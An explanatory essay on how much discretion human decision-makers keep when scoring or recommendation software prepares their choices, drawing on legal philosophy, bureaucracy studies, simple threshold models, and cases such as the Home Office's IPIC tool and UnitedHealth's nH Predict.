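# How much discretion people keep when a system prepares their decision

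## Discretion, recommendations and overriding

Discretion is a decision-maker's freedom to choose between outcomes by their own judgement, within the rules. Teachers use it when they place a pupil in a maths group, nurses when they judge which patient a doctor should see first, and recruiters when they pick people to interview. In many workplaces, a computer system now scores the cases, sorts them or proposes an answer before a person decides. How much discretion that person keeps depends on the details of the arrangement.

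Suppose a recruiter has two working days to choose twelve people to interview from 400 applicants for one post. Software has scored each application from 0 to 100 and listed them from highest to lowest. Reading one properly takes her about four minutes, so reading them all would take nearly 27 hours. She reads the first 50, skims the next 30 and picks her twelve. Nobody has told her to follow the scores, and company policy lets her invite anyone on the list, including number 312. In practice, she chose among 80 people. Her only decision about the other 320 was to stop reading, and the software's ranking determined who they were.

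### Who has discretion

Philosophers of law use "discretion" in more than one sense. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, likened discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because there is a ring around it. In his first weak sense, an official has discretion when the standards that bind her take judgement to apply. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, the sergeant may have to think hard about who they are, but his answer can be right or wrong. In a second weak sense, an official has discretion when nobody can review or reverse her decision. In the strong sense, she has discretion when the standards do not bind her on the decision at hand, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men. Others can still call the sergeant's choice stupid or spiteful, but they cannot say that he disobeyed.

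Dworkin argued that judges lack strong discretion even in hard cases. A later reply, *Dworkin as Quixote*, objected that the writers he attacked had mostly meant discretion in the weak sense. Discretion at work is also usually weak. A recruiter has to find the applicants who best fit the job, and a teacher has to find the level at which a pupil will learn most. So a system's output can be mistaken, and so can a person's correction of it. The second weak sense is finality, which is what an employer promises by saying that a human makes the final decision. The recruiter has the final decision on all 400 applicants, but she exercised judgement on only 80 of them.

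The classic argument for why individual discretion matters comes from political science. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public employees who deal with citizens face to face, including teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. Teachers decide whom to suspend, and police officers decide whose behavior to overlook. Lipsky argued that such decisions together "add up to" the agency's policy, whatever the legislature wrote. He doubted that more rules would change this, because welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could apply them only selectively, and because much of the work called for a response to the particular child or quarrel.

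His cases also show that discretion can be used for good or ill. American veterans' hospitals could not treat outpatients, so doctors put people on a list for pre-admission tests and treated them that way, though few were ever admitted. In Boston in 1968, the housing authority tried to integrate its projects by offering applicants places only in the three with the most vacancies. The rule was meant to remove the staff's discretion, but under the pressure of work they regained it. Staff who wanted to keep favouring elderly white applicants coached them to apply as emergencies, while other people's files went missing.

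*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers removed officers' discretion at the Dutch student grants office over several decades. Officers once knew their students and judged each case, sometimes badly. One head of department refused a grant because he had seen the applicant arrive by car. From the mid-1960s the office mechanised one step after another, and each step forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986 the computer decided alone, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected.

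Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved to the people who turned the statute into software. These designers had to decide what the statute's vague terms meant, and their decisions applied to every student at once. Those decisions could be wrong. For example, an administrative court rejected the way the designers had translated the rules on travel expenses.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it applies to teaching, nursing and policing. Their 2020 review with van Eck, *Automated Discretion*, kept to the same limits and reported that later research had only partly confirmed the shift. Staff can still influence a system's result through the data they enter. Jorna and Wagenaar, whom the review cites, concluded that operational staff keep their freedom of interpretation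 and that information technology merely hides it. The recruiter's case lies somewhere between these factories and professions such as teaching. No statute determines whom she interviews, but someone, probably unknown to her, decided what would raise a candidate's score.

Public records seldom show how much discretion people keep when a system prepares their decision. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, coded all 409 entries in the Canadian government's register of its AI systems and found that the entries describe tools and efficiency but obscure the discretion needed to run the systems. They did not study the offices behind the register, so the finding concerns only what an outsider can learn from it.

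### Scores, rankings, recommendations and automatic decisions

The recruiter's software could produce four kinds of output. A score attaches a number to one case, such as 72 for an application. A ranking puts cases in order, so an applicant's place in it depends on who else applied. Neither specifies a decision. A recommendation is an output that names or implies one, such as "invite", "reject" or a red flag beside a name. An automatic decision takes effect without her involvement.

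In practice, scores and rankings can work much like recommendations. A score of 72 comes close to a recommendation once someone announces that the firm usually interviews people above 70. So does a ranking of 400 applicants when there are twelve interview slots, because it suggests interviewing the first twelve. One office can also combine automated and human decisions. Zouridis and colleagues report that a computer decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014. Civil servants decided the rest and had discretion in doing so, but the system had selected those cases, either because it had flagged possible fraud or because a family's international situation left gaps in the data.

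### Four ways of narrowing a choice

A system can let a person make the final decision and still narrow her choice. It can filter what she sees, order what she sees first, set the answer that applies if nobody acts, or make it burdensome to depart from its recommendation. Such a system might propose a difficulty level for each pupil in a school, list candidates for a firm, or propose a care pathway (a standard sequence of tests and treatment) in a hospital.

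| | School: difficulty level | Recruiter: candidate order | Hospital: care pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The teacher's screen omits levels above the pupil's predicted range. | Applications that score under 60 never reach the recruiter's list. | The menu omits pathways for which the patient's record lacks a qualifying test. |
| Ordering | The proposed level stands first in a list of nine. | The highest scores fill the first page. | The short-stay pathway stands at the top and the specialist unit on a second screen. |
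| Default | The pupil starts on the proposed level on Monday unless the teacher changes it. | After five days the software sends rejections to everyone still unopened. | The system orders the pathway's tests after an hour unless a doctor cancels them. |
| Costly departure | A change of level needs a form and the head of department's approval. | An invitation to a low scorer needs a written reason, which a manager reads. | A doctor who leaves the pathway must phone a consultant; one who follows it clicks once. |

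Filtering limits discretion most completely, since even a diligent person cannot disagree about a case she never sees. If the firm counts how often she departs from the software, the count also leaves out the hidden applicants. Ordering keeps every application visible but influences which ones she reads when time is short, so it has little effect with eight applications and a large one with 400. A default becomes the decision unless somebody steps in before the deadline. It differs from an automatic decision only in that chance to step in, which may be small on a busy ward.

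The burden of overriding is different because it acts on someone who has seen the case, formed a view and disagrees with the recommendation. It is the time, paperwork, need for approval, blame or discipline that falls on a person who departs from the recommendation and not on one who accepts it. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats departures as scarce, limited by free places, managers' scrutiny and time. In its model, a caseworker in a homelessness service decides between two households that need the same place in each of a series of rounds. The standing rule gives the place to the more vulnerable household, but sometimes the other would benefit more. The caseworker can depart from the rule only a fixed number of times, so each departure leaves her with one fewer for later rounds.

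With τ rounds and k departures left, she should depart only if today's gain Δ is at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining rounds. The difference is what one saved departure is worth to her. Take the smallest case, two rounds and one departure, and suppose that half of all rounds offer no gain while the other half offer 10 units on average. A saved departure is then worth 5. If today's gain is 4, she follows the rule, although she believes that it gives the worse result. An observer who saw only her decision would take it for agreement.

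Pokharel and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of distributions, how often such a caseworker departs does not depend on the size of the gains. If every gain were a thousand times larger, she would depart exactly as often, because the value of waiting would grow equally. Her rate of departure depends instead on the shape of the distribution. Where a few cases offer enormous gains and most offer little, she saves her departures for those few. The model is a simplification, since few real workplaces set an explicit quota, but it shows why we can't tell from a low rate of departure alone whether people are content with the system or how much good further departures would do.

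None of the four is wrong in itself. A filter that removes applicants without a legally required licence only applies a rule the recruiter would have had to apply anyway, and a demand for written reasons might have restrained the housing clerks in Boston. But all four leave the written rules about who decides unchanged, so a person can keep formal authority, the right to decide, while losing real authority, the actual control over what is decided.

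### Overriding and going along

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. It can correct a wrong recommendation, as the word suggests, but it can also replace a right one with a mistake. When there are more than two options, the recommendation and the override can both be wrong. For example, a doctor might reject the software's recommendation of the short-stay ward and send the patient home when the patient needed intensive care.

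Schools supply examples of both kinds. *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education* (Holstein, Aleven and Rummel, 2020) reports that teachers regularly override tutoring software that chooses what pupils do next. Some do it because the built-in sequence does not match the school's curriculum, which the software's designers could not have known. Others move slower pupils on to new material before they have mastered the old, to keep the class on schedule, and sometimes do so knowing that it may harm the pupils' learning. This second kind of override is probably a mistake if the standard is learning, but not if it is keeping to the timetable the school imposed. Similarly, the caseworker in the homelessness model is looking for the household that would gain most, while the rule serves the most vulnerable one. Anyone who calls an override right or wrong therefore has to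 say by what standard, because the software may have been designed to meet a different one from its user's.

Failing to override can also be a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later among clinicians who use decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into two types. In an error of commission, a clinician follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, gives an example of an error of omission, in which a new nurse sees a patient getting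 slightly worse but puts off telling anyone because the system has flagged nothing.

The same essay describes another nurse, who after weeks of false sepsis alarms now dismisses each new one by reflex. She no longer considers whether the alarm is right, so her constant overrides are no better evidence of judgement than automatic acceptance would be.

Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without considering whether it is right. The Dutch grant officers with their button come close to a pure case. People often confuse rubber-stamping with automation bias, but a doctor with automation bias may study a scan for ten minutes and still persuade herself that the software is right, while a rubber-stamper does not look. If the software is usually right, most of what he approves will be right too, which makes the habit hard to notice and easy to keep. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery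 and Surgical Training* warns that surgeons who repeatedly accept a system's output can slide into rubber-stamping, as passive confirmation replaces active reasoning. The warning is a plausible prediction about habit rather than a measured result.

Some rubber-stamping is laziness, but much of it results from the four kinds of narrowing, and asking the individual to take more care doesn't address that cause. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are most critical of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". The recruiter is partly in that position. She may have chosen her twelve interviewees carefully, but if the firm then sends 320 rejections in her name to people whose applications she never opened, those rejections are rubber stamps. In Britain the difference between a considered decision and a rubber stamp matters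 legally, and the data protection regulator has examined how recruiters handle it.

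## Why a free choice can turn into an expected answer

The recruiter with 400 applications has the right to invite applicant 312. She will probably never do so, because she knows nothing about him, whereas the software has at least processed his application. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) argued that directors and executives often approve whatever the people below them propose, although they could refuse, because the right to decide gives little control to someone who lacks the information to use it.

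### Information and the right to decide

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent searches for projects on her behalf. At first all the projects look alike, and at least one would be a disaster. Both can investigate, which takes effort. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. If she knows, she picks the project that is best for her, worth B, and ignores his advice. If only he knows, he recommends the project he likes best. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. She does best to approve it, because refusing every project would bring her nothing and picking blindly could bring the disaster. In that case the agent has real authority over the decision, even though the principal keeps formal authority.

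Before the cost of investigating, her expected return is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB.

Knowing the facts for certain is therefore worth (1 − αe)B to her. If software takes the agent's place and B is 100, knowledge is worth 50 to the reviewer when αe is 0.5. If the software improves until αe reaches 0.95, knowledge is worth only 5, and a sensible reviewer will check far less. Her inattention is a reasonable response to a good system, but it also means nobody looks for the errors that remain.

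Aghion and Tirole showed that overload and urgency both reduce how closely a superior checks an agent's work. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one with a short deadline makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the agent enough. The recruiter faces both overload and urgency.

The paper limits this result in a footnote, noting that even an uninformed principal can sometimes use her right to decide by refusing to approve anything until the agent proves that his project is not the harmful one. A reviewer could do the same with software, provided its output comes with evidence she can verify. In the model, a superior also benefits from giving up control, because a subordinate who expects fewer reversals works harder to find good projects. Software does not work harder when people trust it, so this part of the model does not apply to it. The recruiter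 might, because she is also a subordinate and has less reason to read the applications closely if her manager regularly reverses her overrides.

### What overriding costs the person who does it

A reviewer may accept the software's answer even when she has read the file and thinks the answer is probably wrong. Lack of information doesn't explain this, though it does explain why reviewers approve cases they have not studied. A small model can illustrate how an informed reviewer comes to accept such an answer, but it does not describe any particular office.

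Suppose a reviewer has two options, such as inviting or rejecting an applicant, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. If her decision is wrong, she suffers a loss L, such as a complaint, a bad appraisal or regret, which may be much smaller than the applicant's loss. Overriding takes effort k, such as filling in a form, making a phone call or waiting for a manager's approval. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she escapes a share s of the blame, because she can point out that the system recommended the decision. Let p be her estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong.

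If she follows the system, she loses something only when it is wrong, so her expected cost is pL(1 − s). If she overrides, she pays k for certain, and she also loses L whenever the system was right after all, so her expected cost is k + (1 − p)L. She overrides only if

k + (1 − p)L < pL(1 − s).

Adding pL to both sides gives L + k < pL(2 − s), and therefore

p > (L + k) / (L(2 − s)).

| Situation | L | k | s | She overrides only if p exceeds |
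|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding is free and following gives no protection | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overriding takes effort | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Following removes half the blame | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Effort and protection together | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| The same, with a much larger personal loss | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Following removes four fifths of the blame | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
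| Mistakes hardly hurt the reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 1, she has no reason to override even when she is certain that the system is wrong. The table also shows that when the stakes, L, are high enough, the effort of filling in a form hardly matters, but protection from blame matters as much as before. A hospital that shortens its override form may therefore change little in the gravest cases if its doctors mainly fear having to defend an override. Albright's study of bail decisions offers evidence that protection from blame affects what judges do.

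Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 is a bigger change than it looks. If a reviewer rightly puts the chance of error at 70 per cent in each of 100 cases, a threshold of 0.8 means she accepts every recommendation, and 70 of the decisions are wrong. If she had overridden them all, 30 would have been wrong. Now suppose the system is right nine times in ten, so that she starts each case with p at 0.1. By Bayes' rule, to reach 0.5 she needs evidence that is nine times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. To reach 0.8, she needs evidence that is 36 times as likely, so she may well have good grounds for doubt that still fall short of the threshold.

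The model can't describe inattention, because it begins with p, and a reviewer who has not opened the file has no estimate of her own. It also leaves out the effect of habit. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) hypothesize, but do not measure, that each satisfactory use of a system makes people rely on it a little more, while serious failures come too rarely to correct them. The model also omits deskilling, the loss of ability in people who seldom decide unaided, which would make p itself less accurate. All three would probably lower the number of justified overrides further. Professional pride works in the opposite direction, and some people fill in the form because they think they should.

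### The case for limiting discretion

An employer can have good reasons to discourage departures from the expected answer. When officials decide freely, the result depends partly on who takes the case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,361 cases handled by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who hold bail hearings for people charged with misdemeanours. A magistrate can release the defendant on a personal bond, without payment, or require money first. In cases that looked alike in the court data, a magistrate's own decisions agreed 76 per cent of the time, but those of different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss.

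Most of the magistrates nevertheless seemed to follow a rule. For 17 of the 21, a decision tree of at most five successive questions, about such things as age and pending cases, reproduced at least 85 per cent of their decisions. But the trees differed between magistrates, so the rule applied to a defendant in Houston in effect depended on the magistrate, whom the defendant could not choose.

These figures probably overstate how orderly each magistrate was. Before fitting the trees, Manchanda and colleagues removed the roughly 18 per cent of cases that no good model of the magistrate could predict. That raises the 85 per cent, and probably the 76 per cent too, because it excludes cases in which a magistrate broke her own pattern. They also had no data on what defendants did afterwards, so nobody can tell from the study which magistrates were right. A single rule would have ended the disagreement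 without necessarily leading to good decisions.

The argument from accuracy goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. Later reviews have broadly supported this finding. One reason is that formulas weigh the same facts more consistently than tired clinicians do.

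It is less clear how far this applies to officials who decide with a system's help. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and separated three questions that people often confuse: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better once they have it. On the first question, they cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which makes the tools' predictions useful but far from decisive.

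Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the comparisons of software with judges as mixed. Laboratory studies give people and software the same task but leave out much of what a judge would know. Court records are more realistic, but they can't show whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back for trial. When judges decide with a tool's help, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find at most modest effects so far, and they note that judges often override the tool. So Meehl's record is more direct support for letting a formula make a prediction than for giving the formula's answer to someone who may ignore it. An employer persuaded by Meehl has a reason to restrict overrides, but only where the formula predicts what the decision should depend on.

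### The case for keeping it

Meehl himself said that you should ignore the formula if it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and you know that he has just broken his leg. The Texas files contain similar cases. One defendant's record showed that he had missed a court date, which normally counts against release. At the hearing he explained that he had been in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted him a personal bond. When Manchanda and colleagues read 100 of the cases that their models could not predict, every one was explained by an error on a form, a fact from outside the county or a detail that the data did not record, such as how violent an assault had been.

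People also see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. A judge who notices remorse that the software has no record of also notices a slouch, and may give it weight. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, she draws on unrecorded facts but adds noise, and her overrides improve decisions only if the facts help more than the noise hurts. The studies of override quality try to measure that balance. Courts could record some of the missing facts, such as the severity of every assault, so that a tool could use them. But nobody can design a form with a field for everything a defendant might truthfully say.

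Another reason to keep discretion is that a system may serve only one of the aims that matter. Bail tools predict risk, but judges must also weigh other considerations. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that people can give those other considerations their due weight. He cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight in simulated cases once they had seen a risk score. People can also use their discretion to pursue bad aims, as the housing clerks in Boston did. Green cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. If a tool omits something essential, he would have the agency change the tool or stop using it. That works if the agency can state the missing aim in advance, which would be hard in a case like that of a teacher who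 holds a pupil back a level because the child has just regained some confidence.

The most fundamental objection to a fixed rule holds even when no facts or aims are missing. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022), Binns defends individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones, and argues that only human judgement can serve it. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), explains why better software would not help. A model gives everyone with the same features the same outcome because they resemble people in earlier cases. Adding features makes the groups smaller, but the model still bases each applicant's outcome on their group.

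Individual justice conflicts with the demand for consistency. If every case is unique, nobody can complain that two cases ended differently, and the Texas magistrates' disagreements need no excuse. Few defendants would accept that. The study also weakens the assumption that people provide individual justice, because a magistrate whose decisions fit a five-question tree seems to be generalising much as software would. Unlike the tree, she can stop generalising when a defendant tells her something new. This is a stronger argument for letting her depart from a rule than for having no rule.

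Binns also warns that some people may get more human judgement than others, as happened when the recruiter read only the applications that the software had ranked highly.

Green proposes choosing between these arguments by asking how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, he thinks software should do most of the work, since too much human involvement may make the results worse. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor. In the remaining cases, he would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. The scheme is sensible, but it leaves much of the dispute unsettled because people can disagree about how much discretion a decision needs. An employer who thinks hiring is mainly prediction will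 see less need for discretion than a recruiter who thinks it is mainly judgement.

### Requiring a human, and blaming one

Many governments allow the use of algorithms but require a person to oversee them. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals that take this approach. He argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, and that requiring it does harm by reassuring everyone that a flawed algorithm is safe to use. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms are supposed to predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to catch their mistakes.

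Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some. The court could answer that a score can properly confirm a judge's view or prompt a second look. Still, the court had serious doubts about the tool and allowed it on the condition that judges used their discretion, which is the pattern Green describes. His evidence is weaker for the wider claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad tools. He shows how officials justify their tools, but not that they would have given them up without the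 promise of a human check.

The same promise can shift responsibility to people lower in the organisation. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest to the machine takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

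One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline attributed the accident primarily to "human error". Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew. The pilots made a basic mistake, and all 228 people on board died. But two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and Airbus already knew about the icing fault and had begun to replace the sensors.

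Elish does not claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen it. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and does not address legal liability.

Her cases seem to contradict the threshold model, in which following the system protects the reviewer, because the Detroit detective followed it and got the blame anyway. The cases and the model can both be right if s varies with the kind of mistake. After an everyday error, a manager who knows what the software recommended will probably excuse the person who followed it. After a scandal, the same manager needs someone to hold responsible. Reviewers meet everyday errors far more often, so they may learn to follow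 the system and then find that doing so doesn't protect them after a scandal, when they most need it.

Green would move responsibility up to the agency, which would have to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that staff can oversee it, and win public approval before using it. He accepts that better design might improve oversight, for instance by asking people to decide before they see the recommendation, but he thinks even perfect reviewers would make a tool look respectable when it is unjust by design. One can object that his proposal also relies on people judging algorithms, though they would do so once, with time and evidence, rather than 400 times in two days.

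In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that oversight as governments now require it is unreliable, but argues that they wrongly picture one person facing one machine. Professionals form their judgement by consulting colleagues, and oversight also depends on their dealings with developers and the people their decisions affect. A confident score may discourage a doctor from asking the colleague who would have spotted the mistake. Her essay is theoretical and does not test whether such contacts catch more errors, but it suggests an explanation for some of the failures Green collects, since many come from experiments in which people worked alone.

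In the threshold model, taking all the blame away from reviewers would reduce L as well as s. As the last row of the table shows, a reviewer who loses little by a wrong decision will not accept even a modest burden to prevent one. An employer who wants justified overrides has to treat a mistake made by following the system as seriously as a mistake made by departing from it, and give reviewers the time and information to tell which mistake they are about to make.

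## Documents from systems in use: how overriding is discouraged

The threshold model used invented numbers for the effort of overriding and the blame that may follow. Employers rarely publish real figures. Most of what outsiders know comes from documents obtained through freedom of information requests or a lawsuit, and from employees who talked to reporters. These sources describe different obstacles to overriding: a British immigration tool makes staff give a reason for disagreeing, an American insurer allegedly held its staff to a numerical target, and a Californian hospital made nurses get a doctor's approval.

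### A reason for every rejection: the Home Office's IPIC

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is software that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses to choose which migrants' cases its staff should look at next. The department explained how it works to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, which included the explanation in its *Decision notice* (2024). Each "business rule" in IPIC includes or excludes people's records according to set conditions. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and staff receive the remaining cases in priority order, each with a suggested action. The Home Office says IPIC is "not trained", so it is probably closer to a long list of written instructions than to a machine-learning model, although the campaign group Privacy International calls it an AI tool.

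Privacy International obtained the training material only after a year of requests and a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office, and the Home Office blacked out parts of it. One document, the Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), is a user guide for the teams that deal with migrants who must report regularly to the authorities. It explains the screen to staff in nine short lessons.

An officer first picks her region, the kinds of action she wants to work on and a range of reporting dates. She can also narrow the search by nationality or reporting centre. A list of recommended cases then appears, with each person's reference number, gender and nationality. According to the guide, she should start from the top. When she opens a case, she finds the person's details under several tabs. Before she decides anything, she must also check the person's records in the Home Office's main casework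 systems, especially the notes. Then she can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

If she accepts, she sees a reminder on the next page to record any updates in the casework system, and she presses "confirm". She doesn't have to give a reason. If she rejects, she has to tick at least one reason from a list. When none fits, she ticks "reason not listed" and must explain herself in writing. Otherwise the written explanation is optional, although the guide calls it "desirable" whichever box she ticks. Putting a case on hold also requires a ticked reason.

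Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this design pushes officials towards accepting, because they have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. It asks what would stop them from rubber-stamping when they face backlogs and demanding targets. The guide confirms that the requirements differ, but the difference is smaller than the word "explain" suggests, since rejecting for a listed reason takes one tick and no writing. Accepting also creates work, because the officer then has to book the action in the casework system. An officer who only wanted to save effort might even prefer to reject.

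A rejection leaves a reason on file that a manager can read and dispute, while an acceptance leaves no reasoning to criticise. In the model, the form hardly raises k, the effort of overriding, but it could raise s, the share of blame an officer escapes by following the system. Whether it does depends on what managers do with the reasons, which the guide does not cover.

Privacy International also reports that staff can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. The group counts this as another push towards accepting, presumably because the officer or a manager can still reverse a rejection after an acceptance would have become final. But the rule could also make a careful officer more willing to reject, because she can take it back. Judging which effect is stronger would require knowing who reopens rejections and how often.

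IPIC has also filtered and ordered the cases before the officer accepts or rejects any of them. She can object that someone should not be on her list. The guide describes separate lists for recommended, accepted, rejected and held cases, but no way to object that someone is missing. The Home Office says IPIC helps to move cases towards a conclusion, so a person it passes over may wait longer.

In the autumn of 2024, in the freedom of information case, the department told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate, and that it has no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because someone still has to enter it in the casework system. The guide confirms this. Its lesson on rejecting says officers "can reject the case" if they think the action is wrong, which permits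 rejection but does not encourage it. Other guides may encourage it.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's account when it ruled that the department could keep parts of its documents secret. It was not deciding how much discretion officers keep. The Commissioner read the withheld passages, but nothing in the notice suggests that he watched officers at work or counted their rejections.

The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC's recommendations are for. The Home Office says IPIC only proposes which case a caseworker should take up, and never recommends whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. Privacy International points out that the training material mentions cases under the EU Settlement Scheme (the route by which EU citizens stayed in Britain after Brexit), bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations. The ICO sided with the Home Office. If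 the Home Office is right, an officer who wrongly accepts a recommendation has usually opened a file unnecessarily, and a colleague may notice later. A careless acceptance can do much more harm if IPIC's suggestions also influence the decision itself.

Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, submitted on 18 August 2025, challenges IPIC and a second program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, this time under data protection law. The group's summary, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. Computer Weekly reported that the submission ran to 94 pages and could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools. No ICO ruling on the complaint has come to light, so inadequate review remains an allegation. The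 Home Office's statement that there are no accept or reject targets is also unconfirmed.

### A target for agreement: nH Predict

An American dispute centres on a target of that kind. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance alternatives to Medicare, the public scheme for older people. When a member leaves hospital for a nursing home to recover, the plan decides how many days it will pay for. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, had a subsidiary called naviHealth that tracked these patients using a program called nH Predict. The program compares a patient with earlier ones and forecasts how long she will need care.

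A forecast of 17 days becomes a recommendation if the people handling the case understand that payment should stop on day 17. Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023), in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, an investigation for the medical news site STAT, reported that naviHealth's managers wanted staff to treat forecasts this way. They reported that the company aimed to keep stays within 3 per cent of the forecast in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023. Former employees told them that staff who missed the target risked discipline and even dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

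UnitedHealth has replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This denial and the reported targets could both be true. The company's reply concerns formal authority, and a doctor may well have signed every refusal. But the former employees describe what happened to people whose patients stayed too long. Those consequences affect real authority, and a record of who signed would not show them.

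A 1 per cent margin is tight. Suppose a case manager has 30 patients, each with a forecast stay of 17 days, and the company judges her on the total. The forecasts add up to 510 days, so a 3 per cent margin lets her patients run over by about 15 days between them, and a 1 per cent margin by about five. One patient with a slow-healing hip could use up all five days, so she has to ration her departures from the forecasts, like the caseworker in the homelessness model.

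Nor could she meet the target by being good at her job. Suppose that the forecasts are right on average, that individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, and that every patient leaves on the day she is ready. The average over 30 patients will then vary by chance with a standard deviation of

8 / √30 ≈ 1.46 days,

while 1 per cent of 17 days is only 0.17. Her average would fall within 1 per cent of the forecast about 9 per cent of the time, and within 3 per cent about 27 per cent of the time. Even if the company minded only overruns, she would miss the tighter target in about 45 per cent of periods. A company with several thousand patients could reasonably use such a margin to check whether its forecasts are accurate overall. Someone with 30 patients can meet it reliably only by moving their discharge dates towards the forecast. The eight days are an assumption,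 and so is the way of measuring, but any realistic spread gives a similar result for so small a caseload.

### What the Lokken case has settled so far

The courts have not yet decided whether the former employees' account is accurate. The families of two dead policyholders sued in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*) and hope to represent other members in a class action. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors and end payment too early.

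According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims, but he let the families continue with the claim that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance documents. The plaintiffs argue that those documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. The lawsuit bears on discretion because a court may have to say whether a physician who followed a forecast her employer expected her to follow made the decision in the sense the contract meant.

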